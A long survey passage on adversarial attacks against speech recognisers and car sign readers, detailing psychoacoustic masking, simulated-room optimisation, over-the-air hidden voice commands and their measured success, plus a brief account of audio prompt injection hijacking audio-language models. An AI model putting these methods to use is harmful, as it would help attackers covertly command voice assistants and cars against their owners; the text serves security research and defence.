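*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved from DeepSpeech to wav2vec 2.0 and then to OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 is trained on unlabelled speech before it is trained on transcripts, and Whisper generates text piece by piece.

The weakness Carlini and Wagner found also affects newer designs. Olivier and Raj repeated the attack on their seven recognisers, using 100 recordings. It produced the exact target every time on the five transformer models, which have no recurrence. Three of these were versions of wav2vec 2.0. On the two recurrent models, it succeeded 66% and 91% of the time and needed more noise. Recurrence may therefore make targeted attacks harder, as Carlini and Wagner's explanation implies. The pattern doesn't hold for all attacks, since the recurrent models were easier to push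 into arbitrary errors.

The same experiments qualify the finding that gradient-based speech attacks almost never transfer between models. Olivier and Raj built attacks on one wav2vec 2.0 model and played the files to another that shared its pretrained network. The second model's transcripts had a word error rate of 48% or 61% against the attacker's sentence, so they contained many of the target words. Transfer between unrelated models was weak. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) also found little transfer between DeepSpeech and a transformer.

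*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) modified an existing attack to work on Whisper. The ordinary version worked poorly because the first piece of the transcript was unusually hard to change. Doubling that piece's weight in the loss solved the problem. Across nine Whisper models, the modified attack produced the transcript "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 53% to 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the model. The models trained on several languages were harder to attack than the English-only ones.

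Attacks on audio files now extend to models that hold a conversation or use tools. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tampered with recordings that users might give to 13 such models. They caused the intended misbehaviour in 79% to 96% of cases on average, without knowing what the user would ask.

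Carlini and Wagner's attack needs the complete recording in advance and about an hour of computing per example. Xie and colleagues point out that a live speaker finishes talking before such an optimisation ends. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) avoid this problem by putting a reusable sound of about one second before the speech. When they supplied the sound as part of an audio file, it produced the attacker's transcript 93.4% of the time on average across 13 recognisers, whatever the speaker said next.

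### Hiding noise beneath louder sounds

Carlini and Wagner's decibel limit compares only the loudest moments of the speech and the perturbation, so a faint hiss counts the same under a loud vowel as in a pause, where it is much easier to hear. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard parts of a recording that listeners wouldn't miss, and an attacker can put a perturbation into the same parts.

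The masking threshold is the level below which a listener can't hear an added sound. It depends on the added sound's frequency and on what else is playing. A loud sound masks frequencies above its own better than those below it. Under the formulas in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), an 80 dB tone at 1,000 hertz hides sounds of up to about 59 dB at 1,170 hertz, but only up to about 45 dB at 850 hertz.

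Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) were the first to build masking into such an attack, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser of the older hybrid type. They calculated the masking threshold for every moment and frequency of the original recording, then scaled the gradient at each step so that the optimiser made larger changes where the noise was further below the threshold and stopped adding noise where it had reached the threshold. A tolerance setting let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a fixed number of decibels.

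They also had to choose which speech sound the network should detect in each frame. Spreading the target text evenly over the recording was the simple option. A better one was forced alignment, a procedure that finds the timing at which the target text best fits the sounds already present. The team compared the versions on 70 recordings:

| Version | WER against the attacker's text | Average excess over the thresholds |
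|---|---|---|
| No masking, even spacing | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Masking with 20 dB tolerance, even spacing | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Masking with 20 dB tolerance, forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

Masking made the noise less audible but the attack less accurate, while better timing improved both. Raising the tolerance made the attack much more accurate. After 1,000 steps on speech recordings, the WER was 129% with no tolerance, 77% with 10 dB and 5% with 40 dB. In another test, the team let each attack run for up to 5,000 steps and stopped once the transcript was exactly right. Between 91% and 98% of attacks succeeded, depending on the tolerance and on whether the recording was speech or music. The often-quoted 98% comes from speech with a tolerance of 40 dB, the loosest setting in that test.

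Twenty-two listeners in a soundproofed room typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was almost the same on the original recordings (12.59%) as on the altered ones (12.61%), and nobody understood the hidden text. The noise may still have been audible, because 27 listeners who rated sound quality usually scored the originals highest, though they preferred attacks with masking to attacks without it. The team fed every file directly to the recogniser, assuming a perfect channel.

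Researchers still disagree about the right limit on audio perturbations. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) states its perturbation budget in decibels relative to the masking threshold, so 0 dB is the edge of audibility. Xie and colleagues agree that a max-norm limit matches hearing poorly, but they chose a simpler limit on the perturbation's total energy relative to the speech.

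### Masking as part of the loss

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that generates its transcript piece by piece and therefore has no CTC loss. They used its ordinary training loss, which is low when the network gives each piece of the target sentence a high probability. To this they added a penalty for audible noise:

loss = network loss(x + δ, target) + α·masking loss(x, δ)

The masking loss is the amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold, averaged over all frequencies. Suppose the thresholds at three frequencies are 60, 45 and 30 dB, and the perturbation measures 55, 50 and 20 dB. Only the second exceeds its threshold, by 5 dB, so the loss is 5/3, or 1.67. The first and third add nothing, so making them quieter would not reduce the loss. The optimiser can therefore leave a fairly strong perturbation under a loud vowel.

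To find the thresholds, Qin's team cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, each 0.128 seconds long, and measured the energy at each frequency. They picked out the peaks that were audible and stronger than their close neighbours, then worked out how much each one masks the frequencies around it. They added these effects to the level of the faintest sound a person can hear in silence. The thresholds depend only on the original recording, so the team calculated them once.

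Minimising both terms from the start didn't work well, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the thresholds while it is still learning to fool the network. The team split the work into two stages:

1. For 1,000 steps, ignore masking and look for a small perturbation that produces the target. Start with a limit of 2,000 on any sample, about 6% of the 16-bit range, and tighten it after each success, as Carlini and Wagner did.
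2. For 4,000 steps, remove that limit and include the masking loss. Every 20 steps, raise α by a fifth if the attack works at that moment. Every 50 steps, lower it by a fifth if the attack fails.

The second stage makes the perturbation as hard to hear as possible while keeping the attack successful. It may even increase the perturbation's peak amplitude, provided that louder speech masks it.

The test used 1,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, each with a different target sentence of about the same length. The attack produced the exact target every time. Olivier and Raj later found that the masking version did almost exactly as well as Carlini and Wagner's on their seven recognisers, so making the noise less audible reduced the attack's success on audio files little, if at all.

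### Adding simulated rooms

When Qin's team passed Carlini and Wagner's examples and the masked examples through simulated rooms, their success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The simulation added reverberation but did not imitate a cheap loudspeaker or a noisy street, so reverberation alone made the attacks fail.

For each simulated room, the team calculated an impulse response and convolved the recording with it. The team assumed that the attacker knew the range of possible rooms but not the actual room. The attack therefore used EOT to minimise the network's average loss over random rooms from that range, with a limit on the change to each audio sample.

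Qin's team simulated 1,000 rooms for designing attacks and another 100 for testing them. They first optimised a small perturbation to work in one randomly chosen room. They then raised the limit on how much it could change each audio sample by 300 or 400, about 1% of the 16-bit range, and required it to work in ten random rooms at once.

The team fine-tuned the perturbation with the masking loss to make it less audible. They calculated this loss for the perturbation before it entered the room, which avoids working out new thresholds for every echo pattern. A room strengthens or weakens the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor at each frequency, so a perturbation that the speech masks at the loudspeaker should stay roughly masked at the microphone.

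In the table, the correct transcript is what the speaker said for clean speech and the attacker's target sentence for an attack. The file tests used 1,000 recordings, and the room tests used 100.

| Input to Lingvo | Exact transcript | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, file | 58.60% | 4.47% |
| Masked attack, file | 100% | 0% |
| Clean speech, simulated rooms | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Attacks designed for files, simulated rooms | 0% | not reported |
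| Attack designed for rooms, limit raised by 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Attack designed for rooms, limit raised by 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Attack designed for rooms and masked | 49.65% | 22.98% |

In simulated rooms, Lingvo produced the attacker's full sentence about twice as often as it transcribed clean speech without a mistake. But the word error rates were nearly equal, so when an attack failed, Lingvo must have got more words wrong than it typically did on clean speech.

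The 50% success rate for the masked version may be too high. The optimisation found a less audible version that still worked in eight out of ten random rooms for only 81% of the room attacks. Qin and colleagues do not make clear whether the 50% includes the other 19%. If it doesn't, and all of them would have failed, the success rate for the whole set is about 40%.

### What listeners heard

Qin's team recruited 80 people online to judge clips through headphones and discarded the answers of three who failed simple checks. Some listeners heard one clip and said whether it contained any noise, such as static or an echo. Others heard a clean clip and an altered one, and either picked the more natural one or said whether the two were identical. The team later ran the same three tests on the attacks designed for rooms.

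| Listeners' response | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked, for files | For rooms | For rooms and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 66% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| Picked out the clean clip | 82% | 66% | 97% | 89% |
| Thought the two clips differed | 76% | 24% | 95% | 71% |

For the masked file attack, the 23% who heard noise was not statistically significantly different from the 19% who heard noise in clean clips. But when listeners could compare two clips directly, they picked out the clean one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Also, 24% thought the two clips differed, compared with 15% when the team played the same clip twice. A person who hears only the altered recording would probably not notice the perturbation, but it isn't strictly inaudible.

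In the room version, listeners heard noise in 83% of the attack clips even after masking, compared with 6% of the clean ones. The clean baseline was lower than the 19% in the first study, probably because the obviously noisy clips made the clean ones sound cleaner by comparison. The masked file attack was 4 percentage points above its baseline, and the masked room attack was 77 points above its own. Qin's team produced perturbations that few people noticed and others that survived simulated echoes half the time, but did not achieve both in the same recording.

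Even the result for audio files depends on how the attack is implemented. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) used a more detailed masking model against another recogniser. Its 25 listeners judged 36% of the masked clips to be clean, compared with 82% of the originals. When the attack also had to survive simulated rooms, they judged only 6% of the attacked clips to be clean. Each listener heard only two clips of each kind, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is consistent with Qin's results.

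More computation has not removed the conflict. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised each attack over more than 700 simulated rooms at once. Adding a modest masking penalty raised the computing time from 1 hour to 11.5 hours, but the perturbation still sounded like noise.

### How far a simulated room can stand in for a real one

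Qin's results showed that one fixed perturbation can convey a full sentence despite many different echo patterns, including patterns not used to design it. This had been in doubt after Carlini and Wagner's examples failed so completely. But the 100 test rooms came from the same distribution as the 1,000 design rooms, so the test could not reveal an error that both sets shared, such as a missing loudspeaker or source of background noise.

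Ettenhofer's team showed that an attack can easily overfit even within a simulation. They hid "Please open the door" in recordings and varied the number of room responses used during optimisation. With a fixed pool of 32 responses from various rooms, the attacks produced the exact phrase in 18% of new simulated tests. A pool of 128 raised this to 46%, and generating new responses at every step raised it to 86%. Pools of the same sizes from a single room, with the loudspeaker and microphone in different positions, did about as well as pools from many rooms, so the number of responses seems to matter more than the variety of rooms.

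The attack also worked less well on a longer sentence. With masking and new room responses at every step, the average WER against the attacker's text was 3% for "Please open the door" and 55% for an eight-word sentence. A success rate for a short command in a simulated room therefore can't be assumed to hold for the full sentences that Carlini and Wagner targeted in files.

Qin and colleagues wrote that their robust examples "do not play fully over-the-air" and that a practical threat would require solving this while keeping the high success rate. Ettenhofer's team played its attacks aloud in a small office, but those optimised over the full range of simulated rooms never produced a complete target sentence. The team suspected that the simulation had left out the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone.

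## Speech attacks played aloud in real rooms

Ettenhofer's attacks failed when played in an office, but researchers had made speech attacks work through a loudspeaker as early as 2016. That year, in *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues got phones to recognise commands in sounds that many listeners couldn't understand. As far as they knew, nobody had yet done the equivalent with images by making a harmless-looking object that a classifier gets wrong in photographs. They had more freedom than Carlini and Wagner did two years later, because they could make any sound and didn't have to preserve an existing recording.

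### Removing what only people need

People use some of the detail in speech that a recogniser's compact summary of each frame leaves out. Carlini and colleagues exploited this difference with a method that Vaidya and others had proposed the year before:

1. Generate the command with a text-to-speech program.
2. Reduce it to the kind of summary that recognisers use.
3. Rebuild a sound from the summary alone, with added noise.
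4. Play the result to the recogniser and to a person. If the recogniser fails, keep more detail in step 2. If the person understands, keep less.

The recogniser extracts roughly the same features from the rebuilt sound as from the original command, but the rebuilt sound lacks detail that a human listener would use. The attacker doesn't need to know how the recogniser works, only what it outputs for each attempt.

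The team tested three phrases on a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's recogniser, in a furnished 12-by-6-metre conference room. The loudspeakers stood about three metres from the phones, and ceiling speakers added noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. With the commands at 88 dB and the background at 73 dB, the phones recognised 85% of normal commands and 60% of disguised ones. Paid online workers also typed out what they heard, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcript had the right meaning.

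| Phrase | Phones, normal | Phones, disguised | People, normal | People, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The disguise worked best on "OK Google", which the phones recognised as often as before while the share of people who understood it fell to a quarter. Disguising "Call 911" made it harder for the phones to recognise but no harder for people to understand. The researchers had chosen that clip because they believed it was unintelligible, but this was hard for them to judge because they already knew what it said. They also suspected that American listeners were primed to recognise the phrase. Testing candidate clips first on people who didn't know what they said would have caught the mistake. The workers could replay each clip and earned a bonus for every correct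 answer, so a phone's owner who heard a command once would probably understand less than the workers did.

The phones stopped detecting speech when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than 5 dB louder than the background. The team suspected that Google had designed the recogniser to ignore distant sounds. A sound of 88 dB is much louder than conversation, so people in the room would notice it even if they couldn't make out the words.

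### A command tuned to one loudspeaker

To make commands that nobody could understand, the team attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters they knew. Sphinx treats each speech sound as a series of three states and looks for the most likely path through them. The white-box attack searched for any sound that would take Sphinx along the right path, whether or not it resembled a spoken command. A speech sound normally lasts about a dozen frames, but the attack used only four where it could, because Sphinx, unlike human listeners, is fairly insensitive to how long a state lasts.

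Sphinx recognised over 90% of the resulting phrases when given the audio files directly, but it couldn't transcribe them when the team played them aloud. The sounds contained sharp spikes that a loudspeaker can't move fast enough to reproduce. Penalising the spikes helped, as did modelling how playback changes the features, but neither was enough. The team then included the loudspeaker and microphone in the optimisation, much as Xu's team later did with a printer and a phone. They played and recorded each candidate sound, then shifted the target to compensate for the error. For example, if a feature should be 10 and the recording gives 8, the next attempt aims for 12.

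After 32 hours, the white-box attack produced a working sound for "okay google, take a picture". The team played it 100 times from half a metre away in a large, almost silent room, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. All 100 plays used the same sound and the loudspeaker it was tuned to, so the method's success rate with other sounds or loudspeakers may differ. The listening tests had more data, with 377 transcriptions of white-box commands. One had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. When the team placed a hidden command between two spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

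Carlini and colleagues also tried several defences. A beep or a flashing light can tell owners that their phone has accepted a command, but owners may learn to ignore these signals. Phones could instead ask the user to solve an audio puzzle like those websites use to keep out bots, but Google's recogniser solved more than half of one supplier's puzzles perfectly, and more than two thirds of another's.

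Another defence deleted audio samples at random, on the theory that machines can only just recognise disguised commands. Deleting 8% of the samples reduced correct transcription of black-box commands from 41.74% to 26.60%, and of normal speech by only 1.06 percentage points. Deleting 20% reduced correct transcription of the commands to 7.49%, but also reduced that of normal speech by 14.35 points. A simple classifier did much better, detecting 99.8% of black-box commands and wrongly rejecting 0.2% of normal ones. However, it had been trained on black-box commands, and it caught only 69.3% of 51 white-box commands. None of these attacks tried to evade the defences, and the researchers acknowledged that a future attacker might.

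### Hiding a command in music or speech

Listeners may not understand a burst of noise, but they notice that it is odd. An altered recording of a song or speech is less suspicious because people expect to hear the original. The alteration has to be small, though, and small perturbations are fragile. Simulated rooms had already destroyed the ones in Carlini and Wagner's examples.

Five teams got altered or overlaid sounds to work in real rooms between 2018 and 2020. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) hid commands in pop songs. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma) used four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and an Owl City song. Schönherr and colleagues designed Imperio to work in rooms the attacker has never visited. In 2020, *Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues) extended the range to several metres, and *AdvPulse* (Li, Wu and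 colleagues) played a short sound while somebody else was talking. All five attacks needed the target model's parameters.

| Attack | Target | Chosen output | Room and distance | Main result | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Kaldi | Commands of 10 and 12 words | Meeting room, 1.5 m | 60% to 96% | Words |
| Yakura and Sakuma | DeepSpeech | Phrases of 2 or 3 words | Meeting room, 0.5 m | 100%, after selection | Plays with the exact phrase |
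| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | Any text | Four rooms, 1 to 6 m | 0 to 5 out of 20 | Examples transcribed exactly |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSpeech | Commands of 1 to 5 words | Office, up to 8 m | 90% at 6 m | Plays with the exact command |
| Li and colleagues | Command classifier | One of ten words | Office and bedroom, about 2.7 m | 87% to 92% | Plays with the chosen word |

The results are not directly comparable. Yuan and colleagues measured the percentage of words in a command that Kaldi decoded correctly. Their best score, 96%, was for a twelve-word command. If Kaldi had got one word wrong in every play, the score would still have been 92%, even though it never decoded the complete command. The score also depended on the equipment. The same song reached 96% on a portable JBL loudspeaker, 70% on a broadcast speaker and 60% on a laptop.

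Yakura and Sakuma counted only exact phrases as successes, but they chose which examples to report after playing them. For each combination of music and phrase, they saved 500 versions at different stages of the optimisation and played each one ten times, which took over 18 hours. They then reported the quietest perturbation that had succeeded every time, both through a loudspeaker and over an FM radio. A version that works 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so about six out of 500 such versions would pass by chance. An attacker can select examples in the same way, but only with access to the room or one much like it.

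Chen and colleagues have the strongest count of successful attacks. They played each example 100 times at each position and counted a success only when the whole command was recognised correctly. They used a high-quality loudspeaker in a quiet office, which favoured the attack. They also kept the commands short relative to the recordings that carried them, and success fell when they used more letters per second of audio.

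### Preparing for an unknown room

An attacker who can't record in the target room has to guess how the room will change the sound. Yuan and colleagues simplified the problem by ignoring echoes. They first measured the noise added by their loudspeaker and microphone, but attack songs made with those measurements might work only on those devices. They switched to random noise within a fixed range, and the new songs also worked on other loudspeakers.

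Yakura and Sakuma modelled more of the channel. They optimised the perturbation δ so that DeepSpeech would transcribe the following signal as the target phrase:

h ∗ (x + bandpass(δ)) + w, averaged over random h and w

The filter keeps only frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 hertz, which the equipment distorts less. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution with a room impulse response h, taken from a set of 615 recorded by other researchers, and w is random noise. The team repeated the attack with the phrase "hello world", leaving out parts of this model. Without the room responses, the attack still worked, but the perturbation had to be 13.5 dB stronger (22 times the power) relative to the Bach clip and 15.6 dB stronger (36 times the power) relative to the Owl City song. Without the filter or without the noise, the team found no version that worked.

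Schönherr and colleagues simulated rooms instead of collecting recordings. Ten numbers describe each room: its length, width and height, three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the reverberation time. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Draw a length and width between 2 and 15 metres, a height between 2 and 5 metres, and a reverberation time of up to one second.
2. Draw positions for the loudspeaker and microphone inside that room.
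3. Calculate the impulse response and put it in front of the recogniser as an extra layer.
4. Adjust the recording for ten steps, then draw a new room.

The attack stops when Kaldi transcribes the target correctly through a separate test response, or after 2,000 steps.

The extra layer is easy to differentiate. In the earlier example, with h = (1, 0.5), each sample affects the recording when it arrives and again, at half strength, one sample later. Suppose the gradients at three successive recorded samples are 2, −1 and 4. The first sample of the attacker's sound then has a gradient of 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, and the second has −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. The optimiser therefore adjusts each sample based on the combined effect of the direct sound and its echo.

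The team cut the responses off after 512, 1,024 or 8,192 samples. At 16,000 samples a second, 512 samples cover 32 milliseconds of echo. In a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, the length of the responses made less difference at the shortest reverberation time, 0.42 seconds, where the WER against the attacker's text was 42.2% with the short responses and 33.3% with the long ones. At 0.65 seconds, the respective figures were 91.6% and 68.7%. The longer responses also led to louder perturbations.

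The researchers then played attacks in three ordinary rooms, with or without a direct line of sight between the loudspeaker and the microphone. They made 20 examples, discarded any that would have overloaded the loudspeaker, played the rest five times each, and counted those that Kaldi could transcribe without a mistake.

| Room | Reverberation time | WER, clear path | Exact, clear path | WER, blocked | Exact, blocked |
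|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 0.80 s | 40.0% | 2 of 20 | 71.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 0.74 s | 55.3% | 1 of 20 | 62.0% | 0 of 20 |
| Office, 31 m² | 0.64 s | 74.0% | 1 of 20 | 82.7% | 1 of 20 |

Blocking the direct path between loudspeaker and microphone made the attack less effective in every room. In the lecture and meeting rooms, the hidden loudspeaker was under a table and closer to the microphone than the visible one, so distance can't explain the drop there. For the blocked test in the office, the loudspeaker was outside the open door, and one example still worked.

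Schönherr and colleagues argue that such low counts are enough because an attacker can make many examples and needs only one to succeed. But the attacker still has to know which one will work in the target room, and Imperio's main advantage is supposed to be that the attacker doesn't need to test there.

They also compared the general attack with one tailored to the laboratory, and reported that the general version clearly did better. Its WER was lower for all three kinds of recording, by 23 percentage points for speech. But the two versions tied on the stricter measure, exact transcriptions, with six each. The general attack produced five from speech, one from music and none from birdsong, while the tailored attack produced two from each.

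Chen and colleagues first studied how playing an attack through the air changes it. They played Carlini and Wagner's examples from half a metre away in a chamber lined to absorb echoes, and every transcript still contained wrong letters, so the equipment alone was enough to spoil the attack. But the four phones they tested altered the sound in broadly similar ways, and this effect didn't change with distance. The effect of echoes grew with distance and varied from place to place.

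Their first version averaged over 370 recorded responses, as Yakura and Sakuma had done. It worked almost perfectly within a metre, but at 2 metres only about 60% of commands came through intact. The team suspected that the perturbation had learned quirks of those 370 recordings. They therefore trained a second network, a discriminator, to look at the recogniser's features and guess which of 21 environments the sound had passed through. They then changed the attack's loss to

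loss = CTC loss + γ·(overfitting penalty) − β·(discriminator's loss)

The minus sign rewards the attack when the discriminator guesses badly, so the optimiser removes whatever reveals the environment. The overfitting penalty favours letters that the recogniser still outputs after small disturbances. With both additions, the attack always succeeded within 5 metres, and it succeeded 90% of the time at 6 metres and 50% at 8 metres. Behind walls and partitions, it succeeded at least 85% of the time from 11 of 20 positions. On a cheap Nexus phone, success at 5 metres fell to about 65%.

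These rates are far higher than Imperio's, but the studies used different recognisers, commands and amounts of computing time (five to seven hours for a six-second clip, against 80 minutes for a ten-second clip with Imperio's shortest responses). Comparing the two versions of Metamorph gives better evidence that the additions helped.

### What listeners noticed

Most of these studies state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original recording with that of the perturbation. At 10 dB the recording has ten times the perturbation's power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. When Yuan and colleagues supplied their songs as files, the ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB. For the songs they played aloud, it was below 2 dB, so the perturbation had roughly 70% of the song's power. Relative to the song, that is at least 16 times the power of the perturbations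 in the files, though Yuan and colleagues describe it as slightly bigger.

The researchers surveyed 204 people, and an average of 65% heard something abnormal in the songs made to be played aloud. Most of those who noticed blamed a bad loudspeaker or radio reception. Nobody identified a word of the hidden command, even after several listens.

Yakura and Sakuma needed signal-to-noise ratios ranging from 13.4 dB for "open the door" in the Owl City song to 0.2 dB for "ok google" in the Bach clip. They asked 25 people about each of six examples. Depending on the example, 32% to 56% heard something abnormal, with comments such as "The music seemed a bit fuzzy". Nobody could write down the hidden phrase, even when told that the clip contained a voice. Given a list of eight phrases, no more than 8% picked the right one, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, and most said they weren't sure.

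*Metamorph* tested its attacks on 50 volunteers, who heard a difference between the original and the altered recording about 90% of the time, despite the word "inaudible" in the paper's title. They almost never heard a change in the words. In a second test, they listened to single clips and said whether each was an original. They accepted as originals 88.9% of the real ones and between 19.5% and 42.4% of the attacks, depending on the version.

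The more convincing versions came from a variant that shaped the perturbation to resemble a background sound and left parts of the recording untouched. It worked over 90% of the time only within 3 metres, and it rarely succeeded when something blocked the path. When Schönherr and colleagues added masking to Imperio, the word error rate in the laboratory rose from 33.3% to 69.6%, although two of the 20 examples still worked. In both studies, making the noise quieter or better disguised made the attacks less accurate.

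### A short sound over live speech

All the attacks above require the attacker to play the whole recording. Li and colleagues wanted to interfere with a person who is speaking, without knowing what they will say or when. Their attack plays a sound of half a second from a nearby loudspeaker. They optimised it so that the model would give the attacker's label to

x + h ∗ bandpass(δ shifted by τ) + w

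Here x is one of many recordings of people speaking and τ is a random delay. The room response h applies only to δ, because the speech comes from somewhere else. A further penalty made δ resemble birdsong, which could pass for a phone notification.

The attack targeted a small classifier that recognises ten words, such as "yes", "stop" and "left". For the indoor tests, a volunteer held a loudspeaker that played recorded words while another loudspeaker played the attack at random moments. The attack made the classifier output the chosen word in 91% and 92% of plays in two office layouts and 87% in a bedroom. In a parked car, playing the attack through the car's own speakers worked in 99 of 100 attempts. At 30 to 40 miles per hour, with road noise at about 65 dB, it worked in 39 of 50. The team also made a speaker-recognition model mistake the speaker for a different person they had chosen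 in 83% to 93% of indoor plays.

Four volunteers then spoke the words into a phone. The app recognised over 95% of what they said without the attack, but returned the attacker's word in 237 of 240 attempts with it. The attack also worked when its sound was quieter than the speaker's voice, which was about 61 dB. It succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at 50 dB, and in 32 of 50 at 45 dB, barely above the noise of the room.

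These success rates don't apply to full sentences. The classifier combines evidence from the whole clip into one decision, so a brief disturbance almost anywhere in the clip can change the outcome. A sound that arrives at an unpredictable moment would have to supply a series of letters or words in the right order to make a system transcribe a chosen sentence.

### Why a chosen sentence is harder than an error

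Playing an attack aloud makes it harder to force a specific transcription but easier to cause some mistake. Suppose a room has a 10% chance of spoiling each word of a command, independently of the others. A five-word command then survives intact 59% of the time and a ten-word command 35% of the time. An attacker who only wanted a mistake somewhere in the ten words would succeed in the other 65% of cases. Echoes and noise help that attacker by causing errors of their own. In Qin's simulated rooms, Lingvo made at least one mistake in more than two thirds of clean recordings.

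At 2 metres, the first version of Metamorph got about 90% of letters right but only 60% of commands. At 4 metres, it still got more than half the letters right but no complete commands. A set of attacks can therefore have a low WER against the attacker's text even when few of them are usable, as happened in Imperio's lecture room.

In a 2026 attack on wav2vec 2.0, Protopopov played each sound ten times from a small JBL loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop's built-in microphone. Without masking, the word error rate (WER) against the target text was 44%, and none of the ten plays produced the exact text. With a modest masking penalty, the WER fell to 9%, and four of the ten plays produced the exact text.

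Masking was expected to weaken the attack, as it did for Imperio, but the attack improved, probably because it was optimised for longer. The algorithm raises the masking penalty only after the attack has succeeded in all of the simulated rooms, so the masked version had to pass that test repeatedly, which took far longer. The experiment did not include an unmasked attack that ran for as long, so the effect of masking can't be separated from the effect of extra optimisation.

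Protopopov also removed parts of the simulation from the masked attack:

| Simulation | Exact plays | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 of 10 | 9% |
| Without the limits of loudspeaker and microphone | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Without random shifts in timing | 1 of 10 | 24% |
| Without rooms | 0 of 10 | 87% |

Each row covers ten plays, so the differences between the first three rows could be chance, but the effect of leaving out the rooms is too large for that. The timing shifts are there because wav2vec 2.0 divides sound into short windows, and an attacker can't control where the first window begins when the sound is played aloud. Protopopov tried to make the noise less audible by raising the masking penalty further, but the number of steps needed grew exponentially, and the attempt ended after 10,000 steps and two days of computing.

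## Tests on commercial cars and voice assistants

Most of the attacks on road signs and speech recognisers needed the target model's parameters, which the makers of cars and voice assistants keep secret. An attacker can develop an attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the product, but often sees only the end result, such as a symbol on a dashboard or a light that turns off. Researchers who tested products under these conditions reported success rates from 6.67% to 98%, but they attacked different functions and counted success in very different ways.

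### One car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), of the car-electronics supplier Harman, tried to make a production car misread speed limit signs. They computed their perturbations on two small classifiers they had trained on German speed signs, using EOT with new random changes of perspective, size and brightness at every step. They then enlarged each perturbation to fit a full-sized sign. A penalty kept the perturbations grey so that they might pass for wear or sun damage.

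The team expected fewer than 5% of such signs to fool the car, and printing hundreds of them was impractical. It therefore screened about 1,500 designs by displaying them on a television. A camera 7 to 15 metres away photographed each altered sign and its clean version from angles of up to 45 degrees, and a classifier not used in the design labelled the photographs. A sign's score was the share of views in which this classifier misclassified the altered version, among those where it classified the clean one correctly. About 100 signs scored above 0.9, and the team chose by hand which of these to print.

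They then drove the car around a track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, past altered and clean signs, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, so it is weak evidence of how often an unscreened design would work. Morgulis and colleagues counted a success when the car reported the attacker's chosen speed, and also when the sign reader froze for about a minute, which was unexpected. They counted a failure when the car didn't react to a sign at all, because ignoring a suspicious sign is reasonable, although a team testing a hiding attack would have counted that as a success.

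### Four cars on a rooftop

Tests on one car can't show whether published attacks threaten cars in general. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not say which four they used, to protect the manufacturers.

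Wang's team tested three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: the 2018 detector stickers by Eykholt's group, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. None of these groups had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the models they were designed for, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

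The team built each attack once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. Testing three attacks from two source models on each pairing gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times by driving across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at the car park's limit of 5 miles (8 kilometres) per hour. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

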